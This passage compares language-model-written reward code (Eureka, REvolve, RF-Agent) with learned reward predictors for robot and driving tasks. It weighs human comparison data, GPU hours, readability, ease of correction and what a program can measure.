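| REvolve | 1,400 comparisons of longer videos, about 14 hours | 112 |
| Eureka | A task description and a measure of success | 400 |
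| RF-Agent | A task description and a measure of success | 80 or 512 |

The 14-hour figure assumes that the two videos play side by side for 35 seconds. For simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues needed half as many comparisons as REvolve, and each took a fraction of the time. Hazra and colleagues argue that REvolve needs far less human data than a learned reward model, and refer to a standard video collection with 650,000 clips. That argument is misleading for simulated robots, because a predictor can read the positions and velocities directly. Even for Atari games, where the predictor had to work from images, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons.

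REvolve needs far more computation still. One round took about 24 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for the humanoid or the robot hand, and about 50 hours for driving, so seven rounds use about 2,700 or 5,600 processor-hours. A reward predictor avoids this extra computation because it learns while a single agent trains. A search with a language model saves human time when simulation needs little computation and a program can check success, but even 80 attempts are too many when a training run takes days or happens on a real robot.

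A reward written as code is easier to read than a learned one. A designer can see that one term rewards speed and another penalizes sharp steering, and can calculate the penalty for a crash. Christiano and colleagues' predictor for robot tasks has two layers of 64 units. For Walker2D's 17 measurements and six torques, that is about 5,800 parameters, none with a meaning a person could name. But a readable reward may still be wrong. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment consisted of only four numbers, and more than half were still wrong in some layouts. Ma and colleagues also found that some of GPT-4's best rewards correlated negatively with the experts' rewards, so an expert who read them might have rejected them.

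Someone who dislikes a robot's gait can correct a learned reward predictor by giving low scores to clips that show it. They don't need to know the reward formula, but the new scores may also change the reward for other movements, which they can discover only by watching more clips. With a hand-written reward, they can change one term and leave the others alone. The agent may still respond unexpectedly because it maximizes the sum of all the terms, and it usually has to train again before anyone can tell. Eureka and REvolve make such changes easier for non-programmers, who can describe the fault in words and let a language model edit the formula.

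Reward code can also use only what a program can measure. REvolve's driving rewards use the car's exact speed and its distance from the planned route, which a simulator supplies without error. A real robot would need sensors for every quantity in the formula, and those quantities may not capture some qualities that people notice, such as nervous driving. A predictor that works from camera images does not need a list of quantities, although it can reward only what the camera shows.
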